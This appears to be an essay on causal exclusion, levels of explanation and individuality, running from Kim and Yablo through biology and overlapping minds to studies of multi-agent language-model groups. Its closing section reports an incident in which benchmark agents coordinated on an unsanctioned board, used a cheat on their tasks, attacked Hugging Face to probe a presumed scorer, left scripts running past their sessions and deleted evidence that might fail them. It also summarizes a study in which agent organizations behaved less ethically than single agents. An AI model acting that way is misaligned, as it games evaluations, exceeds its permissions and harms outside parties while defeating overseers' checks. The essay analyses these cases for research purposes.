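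If the argument is sound, it favours the lowest level. A description of an AI agent's computations would be better than a description of what the agent is doing, and a description of the voltages in its chips would be better still. No middle level could be the best one, and there would be no best level if physics had no finest level.

The single-scale view keeps the form of the argument but replaces sufficiency with a score. Its version of premise 3 is that if one description or candidate scores highest, no overlapping rival counts, so a higher level can now exclude a lower one. The 2013 theory of causal emergence applies this premise to grains, and the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory (IIT) applies it to candidates for consciousness.

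However, this change removes Kim's reason for excluding a level, which was that causes at the lower level already account for every effect. In the example chain with three interchangeable working states and an "off" state, the two-state description has the most effective information (EI), but state 1 is still sufficient for the machine to be working at the next step. The lower level still has effects even though it has less EI, so a supporter of the single-scale view needs some other reason to exclude it.

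### Double counting and definite answers

One possible argument for a single level is that accepting several would count the same causation more than once. In the example chain, the microscale and the four coarser descriptions that score higher have a combined EI of about 4.6 bits. A chain with four states can carry at most 2 bits from one step to the next, so the five descriptions cannot all represent separate causal contributions.

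But this only shows that nobody should add the five figures together. A woman's weight includes the weight of her foot, so adding the two would give the wrong total, but her foot still weighs something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about causes. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot cause her discomfort, and neither cause excludes the other. An analyst can avoid double counting by dividing the credit between levels or by not adding figures from different levels.

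A supporter of a single level could also argue that the question of how many individuals exist must have a definite answer. It does have one once the question specifies what to count. A pack of cards is one pack and 52 cards, and the AI team in the first section is one team and four agents. The argument for a single number is stronger when the number is used in a further calculation, such as a count of votes, offspring or total suffering, because the choice of unit then changes the result.

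### Proportional causes

The best-known argument for higher-level causes comes from Stephen Yablo's 1992 work on mental causation. In his example, retold in the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo thinks it is better to say that red caused the peck than that scarlet did, because Sophie would have pecked at any shade of red. Red is the proportional cause, meaning that it is just specific enough for its effect. Yablo also makes the stronger claim that scarlet did not cause the peck.

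List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), turn this idea into a test. A property F makes a difference to an effect G if two conditions hold:

- (i) In every relevantly similar situation with F, G occurs.
- (ii) In every relevantly similar situation without F, G does not occur.

They illustrate the test with a drug that cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails condition (i), because 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" fails condition (ii), because 200 mg would have cured him too. "At least 150 mg" passes both.

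List and Menzies discuss a real experiment on monkeys like the one in Kim's argument. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average. If the exact sequence had not occurred, another with the same average could have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. The exact sequence therefore fails condition (ii), while the intention passes both. If causes are difference-makers, premise 3 of Kim's argument is false.

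#### Exclusion in both directions

List and Menzies then revise premise 3 to say that a property and its realizer never both make the difference to the same effect. For causes that guarantee their effects, they prove that this is true of only some systems. Two machines from earlier sections can illustrate the possible results.

- The higher level excludes the lower. The machine with three interchangeable modes is in mode 1, and the effect is that it is still working at the next step. "Mode 1" fails condition (ii), because the machine would also keep working from mode 2 or 3. "Working" passes both conditions.
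- The lower level excludes the higher. The machine with two modes can switch off only from mode 2, and it is in mode 2 now. The effect is that it is at risk of switching off at the next step. "Working" fails condition (i), because there is no such risk in mode 1. "Mode 2" passes both conditions.
- Both levels are causes. Suppose a catch holds the second machine in mode 2 whenever it is on, so that mode 1 is too remote a possibility to be relevant. "Working" and "mode 2" now both pass.

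List and Menzies say that in the third case the higher-level cause is realization-sensitive, since the effect would disappear if something else realized it.

These results depend on the effect as well as the system. If both modes of the second machine make a noise, "working" causes the noise, but "mode 2" causes the risk of switching off, so the machine has causes at two levels. Maximizing EI selects the merged description for the whole machine and so omits the cause of the shutdown. This is a strong argument against having one best scale for every purpose.

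The results also depend on which situations count as relevantly similar. List and Menzies follow James Woodward, who thinks this varies with context and scientific discipline. Economists sometimes require a causal relation to hold even when what people know changes. List and Menzies suggest that researchers in the sciences above physics normally require a higher-level causal relation to hold even when the cause's lower-level realizer changes. If so, the higher level usually excludes the lower one. But their suggestion is a claim about scientific practice, and a researcher who cares about rare faults in one machine could reasonably choose a different range of situations.

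#### Kim's reply

Kim says that the exclusion principle concerns causation as production, which he considers stronger than dependence between events. List and Menzies find this notion obscure. If production only means that the effect reliably follows, then when a man takes a contraceptive pill, the pill "produces" his not getting pregnant, though it makes no difference. The example works against that definition, but someone who thinks production is a basic, undefined relation could still accept Kim's argument.

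The response from proportionality also has a gap. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, points out that Kim's side can accept that the firing pattern is not a difference-maker and still insist that the intention is irrelevant because the firing pattern is sufficient for the effect. To answer this, a pluralist has to show that an effect can have a sufficient cause at one level and a difference-maker at another without an implausible kind of overdetermination.

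### When detail is irrelevant

Woodward's more recent position is weaker than Yablo's, because Woodward thinks proportionality permits coarse descriptions but does not require them. A complete physical description would best satisfy his current standard, but nobody ever has one, so the best available explanations are always at a higher level.

In *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), Woodward also explains when a scientist may leave out lower-level detail. The detail is conditionally irrelevant if, once the higher-level variables are fixed, changing it further would not change the effect. This condition resembles the closure test, but it concerns interventions instead of predictions from observed states. It is enough to support pluralism, because it lets a higher-level explanation stand on its own without implying that the lower-level one is wrong.

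Proportionality is hard to extend further because it can favour causes that are too general. Socrates died after drinking hemlock. Any other deadly poison would also have killed him, so "drinking a deadly poison" is more proportional than "drinking hemlock", but "drinking hemlock" seems a good explanation of his death. Yablo's pigeon might also peck if somebody gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated part of her brain with electricity. The most proportional cause of her pecking would then be an odd list of all these things and red targets.

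A cause with irrelevant additions can also pass List and Menzies's test. Black holes exist in every relevant situation, so "a red target and the existence of black holes" passes whenever "a red target" does.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs, such as preferring natural or cohesive properties to arbitrary lists. Woodward would use separate variables for food, tickling and coloured targets, since an experimenter can change each independently and they affect the pigeon through different pathways. These rules are sensible, but they don't follow from proportionality itself, so someone who uses proportionality to choose a level must already have a view about which groupings are reasonable.

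### Whether supervening levels compete

The deeper question is why a property should compete with its realizer at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the replies to Kim into three kinds.

The simplest reply is that the higher-level and lower-level properties are identical, so neither excludes the other. But if human pain is one kind of brain state and octopus pain is another, this reply implies that they are two different properties with the same name.

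Another reply is that each level has its own effect. Suppose a belief causes a woman to hail a cab. The physical state of her brain explains the exact movement of her arm, while the belief explains why the movement was a case of hailing. This does not entirely remove the overlap, because whatever produces that exact arm movement in that setting also produces a case of hailing.

On the third kind of reply, the higher-level property inherits its causal powers from its realizer. It can do only some of what the realizer does, so the two don't compete, just as Gus and his foot don't. This suits coarse-graining well, because whenever the example chain is in the group (1,2,3), it is in one of those three states, and that state does whatever the group does on that occasion.

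The comparison with a firing squad then fails. Each soldier could have fired without the other, so it takes a coincidence for both bullets to arrive together. A property and its realizer are not independent in this way, as List and Menzies note. If the neural firing pattern guarantees the intention, their occurring together is no coincidence.

Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, give the example of a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations, because it is very unlikely that both started the fire. Lightning and climate change don't compete in this way, because they explain the fire at different levels, those of weather and climate. Knowing about both would help someone understand the fire.

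This is the best answer to the exclusion argument. It removes the reason to think that two grains of one system must compete, which undermines both Kim's version and the single-scale version. But it doesn't show that higher levels have causal powers their realizers lack. A pluralist who thinks they do needs a separate argument.

### The objection that pluralism admits too much

If levels do not exclude one another, a theory can easily end up with far too many. Christian List treats levels as descriptions, where one description is higher than another if the first supervenes on the second but not vice versa. These levels need not form a linear order, because two descriptions can each omit something that the other keeps, as in the lattice of partitions.

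Robertson and Wilson reply that levels of description are easy to create, because leaving a decimal place out of a measurement produces a new one. They accept that List can use such levels as part of a theory, but think the theory needs a further ingredient. Other philosophers would abandon levels altogether, and Angela Potochnik argues for this in the same book.

Jansma and Hoel raise the same problem about causes. If every grouping of states provides a cause for every event, each event is "massively overdetermined". The strongest objection to pluralism is that a theory that accepted all the groupings would give no useful information about any of them.

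Pluralists about levels don't have to treat every description as equally good, because they can require each level to pass a demanding test. Jansma and Hoel's rule and the closure test each rule out most groupings of the example chain.

However, many groupings can pass a test because of the same fact, as in the chain with seven interchangeable states, so a pluralist also needs a way to recognize repetitions, such as comparing causal states. A pluralist who meets both requirements can answer most of the objection for small systems with known probabilities.

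### Two kinds of pluralism in biology

Biologists need to count individuals, and their examples show that "many individuals" can mean two things. Pluralism about levels holds that, under a single definition, individuals can exist inside other individuals. Pluralism about concepts holds that different scientific questions call for different definitions of an individual, which may apply to different things.

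Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) allows for individuals at more than one level. A Darwinian individual is a member of a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on traits that affect how much they reproduce, so both cells and animals can qualify. For groups made of smaller living things, Godfrey-Smith asks whether each new group starts from a narrow bottleneck such as a single cell, whether only certain parts reproduce on behalf of the whole, and how well integrated the group is. These are all matters of degree, and a human body scores high on all three while a herd of buffalo scores low.

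Levels can still compete under this theory, but they do so physically. The cells of an animal that grows from one cell have nearly identical genes, and most leave no descendants after the animal dies, so there is little scope for natural selection among them. Godfrey-Smith calls this de-Darwinization. Cancer partly reverses it, because tumour cells vary and compete within the body. The higher level can weaken the lower one without eliminating it, and biologists can study how much it has done so. IIT's exclusion rule, by contrast, disqualifies a part if the whole scores even slightly higher.

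The Hawaiian bobtail squid illustrates pluralism about concepts. It has an organ full of glowing bacteria that help hide it at night. In *Darwinian Individuals* (2013), Godfrey-Smith argues that the squid and its bacteria together are an organism but not a Darwinian individual. Young squid collect their bacteria from the seawater, so the combination does not reproduce as a unit. A virus, by contrast, is a Darwinian individual but not an organism, because it belongs to an evolving population but has no metabolism of its own.

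In *Organisms or biological individuals?* (2016), Thomas Pradeu explicitly distinguishes evolutionary individuals from physiological ones, and he uses the immune system to help identify the physiological kind. The bacteria that a person's immune system tolerates can belong to the same physiological individual as the person's own cells, even though the bacteria have their own ancestors and offspring.

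Pluralism about levels and pluralism about concepts are independent. A biologist could use only the evolutionary definition and find individuals at several levels, or use both definitions and hold that each picks out just one level. The squid is evidence for several concepts, but it does not show that one evolutionary individual can contain another.

Ellen Clarke's survey *The Problem of Biological Individuality* (2010) shows why biologists still need to count individuals carefully under either kind of pluralism. She reviews about a dozen definitions of the individual, based on features such as genetic uniformity, sexual reproduction, bottlenecks and immune responses, and finds that they often identify different individuals. Clarke argues that evolutionary theory needs the concept because biologists measure fitness by counting offspring. She is replying to some biologists who had suggested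 that the concept was dispensable.

Aspens are a difficult case because many trunks can grow from one root system. Suppose a grove expands from 10 trunks to 50. If each trunk is an individual, the population has increased fivefold. If the whole grove is the individual, it has grown but not reproduced. To compare the grove's fitness with another plant's, a biologist has to count individuals the same way in both.

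The demand for a definite count is strongest within a single calculation, which needs one kind of unit. Mixing trunks with groves would make the result meaningless. But a biologist can count trunks when she studies competition for light and groves when she studies the spread of genes. Pluralists can therefore accept that each calculation needs a definite answer without agreeing that only one level exists.

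### Overlapping minds and welfare

Ethics is harder because two overlapping minds may both matter in one calculation. In *Overlapping Minds and the Hedonic Calculus* (2024), Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo consider technology that could connect two people's brains so that a single pain belongs to both minds. They ask whether the pain's badness should count once or twice.

Suppose two people share a headache with a value of −10. If they share nothing else, it seems natural to count −20, because two people are suffering. If they share every thought and feeling except one faint itch, counting −20 seems like counting nearly the same sufferer twice. Roelofs and Sebo find that people have both intuitions, depending on how much the minds overlap.

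They suggest that the intuitions are compatible if welfare is holistic, meaning that a feeling's value depends on the rest of the mind that has it. A headache that spoils one person's concert and another's sleep is part of two very different experiences, so it can count twice. In two nearly identical minds, it is part of nearly the same overall experience, so counting it once makes more sense.

This matters for the brain with one neuron left out, because if a thousand overlapping sets of neurons in one head each had a mind with the same headache, adding up their pain would give −10,000 instead of −10. IIT avoids this by denying that the extra minds exist. Roelofs and Sebo's proposal would instead let someone accept the overlapping minds without multiplying the pain. Double counting is therefore a serious problem for pluralism about minds, but it does not prove that only one of those minds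 is real.

The cases in between are harder. If two minds share half of their states, counting the headache once seems too little and counting it twice may be too much. A value of −15 would be a compromise, but it is hard to say why overlap should reduce the total in exact proportion. If a small mind is inside a much larger one, a pain that fills the small mind might be a minor irritation to the larger one. So even if we agreed on the number of minds, we would still have to work out how badly off each one is.

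## Measurements of group-level organization in language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have measured groups of language-model agents in two main ways. Some look for information that several agents carry together but no single agent carries. Others give the same task to a group and to a single agent and compare the results. Neither approach ranks an agent, its team and its organization against one another.

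### Synergy in a guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is the most direct attempt. It uses a game in which ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, an agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. It can see its own earlier guesses, but not the other agents' guesses or the size of the group.

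Agents that all use the same strategy usually get stuck. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 237, and every agent starts at 25 and keeps halving the remaining range. They soon find that 23 each is too low (230) and 24 each is too high (240). The group can reach 237 only if its members make different guesses, for example if seven guess 24 and three guess 23.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented name, job and personality. The third prompt kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

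He reduced each guess to "high" or "low" and ran three tests for group structure:

- Pairs: how much synergistic information two agents' present guesses carry about their next guesses, taking the median over all pairs.
- Whole group: how well the group's present error predicts its next error, minus the sum of what each agent's guess predicts about it.
- Trios: how much three agents' guesses together predict about the group's next error, and whether they predict more than the best pair among them.

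He compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, and another rearranged blocks of rounds. The p-values below give the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group test, p-value | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
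| Information in trios, p-value | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The whole-group result is weaker than its p-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so it points to a small average tendency but cannot show which groups are organized.

Trios of agents predicted the group's next error only when agents had to think about the others, and even then trios predicted it no better than their best pairs did. Riedl concludes that the agents mostly aligned with the shared feedback and did not form more complex three-agent structures.

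The pair test has a different weakness. It can find synergy between two agents that never interact. If each agent simply repeats its own last guess, high or low, then each agent's present guess gives 1 bit about the pair's next guesses, and the two together give 2 bits. Synergy is the total minus the two separate amounts plus the information they share, which is the redundancy. Both of the redundancy measures that Riedl used count the two separate bits as one shared bit, because they compare only the amounts of information, not what the information is about. The synergy is therefore 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit. Riedl calls one of these measures conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but in this formula an overestimate of redundancy raises the synergy.

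Rearranging the rounds does not rule out this explanation, because it also breaks up each agent's own habits. Riedl also used a better control, a group of simulated agents that halve the range without regard to one another. When he sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, only the groups told to think about others showed pair synergy beyond this baseline (p = 0.025). But those groups failed the version of the test that removes steady trends (p = 0.991), while the other two conditions passed it.

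Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 agents solved the game about as often as GPT-4.1 groups, while Llama 3.1 8B groups solved it at most 14% of the time. The pooled whole-group test was significant for Llama 70B and Qwen3, but not for Gemini or Llama 8B.

These experiments are good evidence that a prompt can change how agents in a group depend on one another. They test pairs, trios and the full group of ten, with individual agents as the baseline for the whole-group score. They do not score any group of four to nine agents, nor do they score single agents as candidate individuals. Positive synergy shows that a group property exists, but not that the group is the best or only level. In the earlier system of two linked pairs, each pair and the whole system scored above zero at the same time.

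### Groups compared with single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared organizations with single agents running the same model. They used ten consulting tasks, in which agents with different roles emailed one another, and two programming tasks, in which a manager divided the work among coders. Each task set a business goal against an ethical concern. For instance, one programming task rewarded a news recommender for views, and false articles attracted more views.

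On the consulting tasks, organizations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.55 higher on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from organizations, gave the organizations' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38, against 0.72 for those from single agents.

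With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and 0.01 on a programming task about treating sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models. They also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that the shape of the organization made little difference.

Transcripts suggest two reasons an organization can behave differently from the model it is built on. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, often ignored ethics, and agents that raised concerns stopped receiving emails. The study compared the organization's final product with that of one agent given the whole task. It did not score individual members or smaller groups within the organization. Splitting a job among people who barely talk could also change the product, so the difference between the two products does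 not show that the organization is well integrated.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, scored both the team and each member. Four different models answered each question alone, discussed it for four rounds and then voted. The percentages below are for 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one model correct |
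|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but their baseline is an ideal judge who picks a correct answer whenever any member has one. No actual member scores that high. Compared with the best single model, the team was one or two questions behind on three benchmarks, level on MMLU Pro, and far behind only on MATH-500. Teams that learned which member was most expert on each question beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but no single model had that information.

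The evidence against teams is stronger in their survival exercises, where agents rank items such as oxygen tanks after a crash. One agent received the expert reasoning. Across three ranking tasks, the team's error was 59% to 82% higher than that agent's, even when everyone knew who the expert was. Members tended to propose compromises, and larger teams did worse. But compromising limited the damage from a member told to sabotage the ranking.

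A team's accuracy is a poor guide to how organized it is. When agents keep compromising, they influence one another strongly, so a team could be highly integrated and still perform worse than its best member.

### Predicting a group from its members

In Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words and scored points when their choices matched. Each agent remembered its recent exchanges. The researchers compared the word an agent chose first, when its memory was empty, to the word the population eventually settled on.

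Populations of 24 agents could strengthen an individual agent's preference, reverse it, or create one where agents had started neutral. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger populations were more predictable, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

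To simulate populations this large, Flint and colleagues first recorded in a table how an agent responds to every possible memory. They then ran the simulations from the table, without querying the model again, and the results closely matched those of real model populations. The group's preference can therefore be predicted from a full table of individual responses and the rules for pairing agents, and it seems surprising only to someone who has tested agents with empty memories.

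*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reports a similar result for 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a political post. Each agent saw the post, how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared it. Baumann and Starnini asked a single agent about each combination of these inputs 200 times and used its answers to predict how far posts would spread through networks.

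The predictions were accurate only if they included the number of accounts an agent followed. When 2 of the 10 accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the probability that the agent shared it was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Predictions that used only the fraction of accounts that had shared a post got its spread wrong, especially in networks where some agents had far more contacts than others.

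Both studies compare individual responses with group outcomes, but neither scores the individual and group levels against each other. They support the modest reductionist claim that the microscale determines what the group does. Hoel and most pluralists accept that claim, so supporting it does not settle whether a group-level description is causally better. The agents in the sharing experiment had no memory and saw only three facts, which makes predicting group outcomes from individual responses much easier than it would be for a working software team.

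### How quickly the number of states grows

The formal measures in earlier sections require a list of a system's possible states, and memory makes that list very long. In the word game, an exchange has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents chooses one of two words. If an agent remembers five exchanges, it has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories once its memory is full. These can be tested one by one, but a population of 24 such agents has about 10⁷² joint states.

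The agents in Flint and colleagues' simulations all respond in the same way and meet at random. Because of this symmetry, it does not matter which agent has which memory, and the number of agents with each memory is an exactly closed description. That description still has about 4 × 10⁴⁸ possible values.

Realistic agents have much more in their prompts. In a simulation from *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), each prompt includes the agent's position, strategy, score, personality and recent history, as well as what its neighbours are doing. Free text can vary even more, since a 100-token message from a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms.

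#### Effective information

Measuring effective information (EI) requires intervening on every state of a system. This is easier with agents than with brains because a researcher can edit the agents' prompts and restart them at will. In the guessing game, ten agents with two states each have only 1,024 joint states.

But she cannot set an agent to "high". She has to give it a particular history of guesses, and two histories that both end in a high guess may lead to different next guesses, so Eberhardt and Lee's objection to ambiguous interventions applies. She could use the full histories instead, but ten agents have about 10⁸⁵ possible joint histories after five rounds.

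#### Integrated information

Computing system integrated information (φs) requires the same interventions, followed by a search for the weakest cut in each of the 1,023 sets that ten agents can form. Agents that answer simultaneously in separate calls satisfy the theory's assumption that units reach their next states independently, but agents that take turns within one time step violate it.

The group's φs also depends on where the researcher draws the system's boundary. In the guessing game, agents affect one another only through the program that adds up their guesses. If the researcher treats that program as background and holds its feedback fixed, no agent influences any other, so the group's φs is zero. It can be positive if she instead includes the addition in the rules that take the group from one round to the next.

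#### Self-prediction and closure

Individuality scores based on self-prediction require long records rather than interventions, because they are estimated from a table of present and next states. For two agents, this table has 16 cells if each agent has two states and 81 if each has three. For all ten agents with two states each, it has more than a million cells. A game of 15 rounds provides only 14 transitions, which is fewer than the number of cells in even the smallest of these tables.

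About 23% of Riedl's games were even shorter, ending before the tenth round. A researcher could restart the same group thousands of times and compare the runs at the same point in each, as Rajpal and colleagues did with simulated ecosystems.

A closure test first needs a macro description, such as the group's total error. Riedl's whole-group test uses the same description but subtracts what each agent predicts separately, whereas closure requires that all the agents together add nothing to the prediction.

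### Estimators for large systems

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend synergy as a common test for AI systems of every kind. They acknowledge that the theory does not specify which parts, target, time scale or measure of redundancy to use. In a language model, for example, the parts could be neurons, attention heads (components that select which earlier text to use) or whole layers. Riedl and Rosas also describe separate work that found more synergy between attention heads in a model's middle layers than in its early or late ones. Researchers have measured synergy both below and above the level of the agent, but in different systems.

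The number of terms in a full decomposition grows so fast with the number of variables that Riedl and Rosas consider the decomposition intractable for six or more. One can instead calculate only selected terms, study small subsets such as pairs, or estimate the overall balance between synergy and redundancy. Each shortcut leaves something out. An average over pairs, for example, misses information that is available only from five agents together.

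*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, January 2026) corrects the whole-group test. The original test subtracts each part's contribution separately, so it subtracts shared information once for every part that carries it. Suppose ten agents all carry the same single bit about the group's next state, and the group's present state carries that bit too. The original test gives a score of 1 − 10 = −9 bits. The paper's first correction adds back the nine surplus copies and gives zero, which is right because the group as a whole adds no information beyond what the agents carry individually.

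Tests of the method used ten simulated birds and ten real fish, with the centre of the group as the macro variable. For the fish, the score rose from −0.01 to 0.98 after the first correction. For a rigid simulated flock, it rose from −1.39 to 0.66. A looser, more lifelike flock had scored highest on the original test, but after further corrections it scored lower than the rigid one. The conclusions therefore depend heavily on the correction.

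The first correction needs only one extra term, however many agents there are, so it would be practical for large groups. Later corrections require much more computation. The fifth needs roughly 200 terms for ten agents and 4 million for 100.

The method requires researchers to choose a macro variable and a measure of redundancy. Sas and colleagues used a measure that treats equal amounts of information as shared. For the two unconnected agents that repeat themselves, with their joint state as the macro variable, the original test correctly gives zero, but the corrected test gives 1 bit. The fish recordings had about 10,000 time steps each, far more than a typical guessing game. Even with enough data, the estimators compare one chosen group variable with individual parts and do not rank teams against organizations.

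### An experiment with agent, team and organization

No study appears to have scored agents, their teams and the organization that contains them with the same measure on the same task. A small experiment with six agents in two teams of three could do this.

In each round, every agent chooses one of two options. Its prompt shows the last choices of its own team and the last majority choice of the other team, and the agent has no other memory. Each agent therefore has 16 possible prompts. Giving all six agents each prompt 200 times takes 19,200 queries and estimates each choice probability with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Since the agents choose independently, the researcher can multiply these probabilities to get the full transition matrix for the 64 joint states.

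She would repeat this under three conditions:

1. Each agent sees only its own last choice.
2. Each agent also sees its teammates' last choices.
3. Each agent also sees the other team's majority choice.

The first condition checks for false positives, because no group should score higher than its members when agents can't influence each other. In the second, the organization's weakest cut should run between the teams and leave no excess. The third condition is the main test, because agents can see information about the other team but may not use it.

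For each condition, she would score all 63 possible groups, including the 18 trios that mix members of both teams. If a measure gives mixed trios scores as high as those of real teams, it would not help much in finding boundaries. She would calculate φs in several states, and she would calculate self-prediction at the weakest cut with all states equally likely.

Questions about grain need separate calculations on the same matrix. A researcher could compare the full description with one that records only each team's majority, check whether the coarser description is closed, and calculate its gain in causal primitives score (CP). Repeating the experiment with reworded prompts and another model would show whether the ranking is stable.

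Longer memories would soon make the analysis harder than the data collection. If agents remember two rounds, each has 256 possible prompts, and the number of queries rises to about 307,000, which is still feasible. But the system has 4,096 joint states and a matrix of nearly 17 million cells. If agents exchange ordinary messages, the researcher would first have to sort the messages into a few types, and try several ways of sorting them, because each is a different choice of grain.

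## What each view implies for AI organizations

A company that deploys AI agents has to decide what to test and monitor before anyone can rank its agents, teams and departments on a single measure. In an AI organization, several agents divide the work and share tools, memory and rules. Choosing a level is harder for such an organization than for an animal or an ant colony, partly because one model can run in thousands of places at once.

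### Candidate levels

There are at least five candidates:

- Model weights: the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a language model responds to a prompt.
- Running instance: one run of the model on one growing prompt.
- Agent: an instance together with its tools, permissions and saved notes.
- Team: several agents that work on one job and exchange messages.
- Organization: all the teams, their shared infrastructure and rules, and perhaps the human staff.

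The last four fit inside one another, as cells, organs and bodies do, but weights don't fit into this order because one set can serve agents in rival companies. Weights also normally stay fixed while the agents work. Something that is always in the same state carries no information from its past to its future, so it would score zero on Krakauer and colleagues' measure of individuality. Yet retraining the weights changes every agent that uses them, so a low individuality score is no reason to leave something out of a safety test.

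An instance and an agent differ in extent. Suppose an agent saves its notes, shuts down and restarts with the notes in its prompt. If the boundary includes the notes, the same agent has continued. If it excludes them, one instance has ended and a new one has started with a document about its predecessor.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a practice program using one specified flaw. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

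Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents soon found a cheat that gave the right answer to any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and reject it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, though OpenAI was not running a scorer of that kind. Words like "expected" here describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which METR could read.

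#### As one collective

Several facts are easier to explain if the agents formed a single collective. One agent with a large budget took over an earlier agent's notes and issued about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also had rules for claiming tasks, putting work on hold and vetoing plans.

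Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. For example, an agent could set up a script to report on the scorer after the agent's run had ended, too late for the result to help that agent. METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

The board also preserved an agent's messages if a reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and copied the first group's method of signing messages. This fits Krakauer and colleagues' idea of an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future. But a library's records also outlast its readers, so lasting records are weak evidence that the group was an individual.

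Evidence that the collective is an individual would be stronger if researchers replaced some of its members and its projects continued as before. It would also be stronger if a short summary of open projects and current rules predicted the group's next steps as well as all the transcripts did, because the group-level description would then be closed.

#### As many agents

Other facts fit a crowd of separate agents with the same problem. METR used an AI system to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

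| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents apparently joined without an assignment, and nearly all had a reason related to their own task. They also differed from one another. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another deleted its reporting script minutes before finishing because the script might have made it fail. A third gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead.

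More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model with similar tasks might well make the same choice separately, so what looks like collective action may be many separate choices. METR suggests that this similarity may also explain how agents understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own.

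Researchers could test this explanation by showing each agent a fixed copy of the board and preventing it from sending or receiving new messages. If about as many agents still chose to attack, live coordination would not be needed to explain why they joined. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident.

#### As both

The individual-level and group-level descriptions may explain different effects. One agent promised to risk its task for an experiment, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and the first seems to have gone ahead. The attempted delay makes sense only given the first agent's own task, and the promise and the pressure only given the group's project.

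Pluralism would gain support if group-level variables predicted which projects went ahead, but we still needed individual transcripts to predict who would refuse. Similarly, in the example of the machine with two working modes, the fact that the machine is working explains the noise, while the fact that it is in mode 2 explains the risk of switching off.

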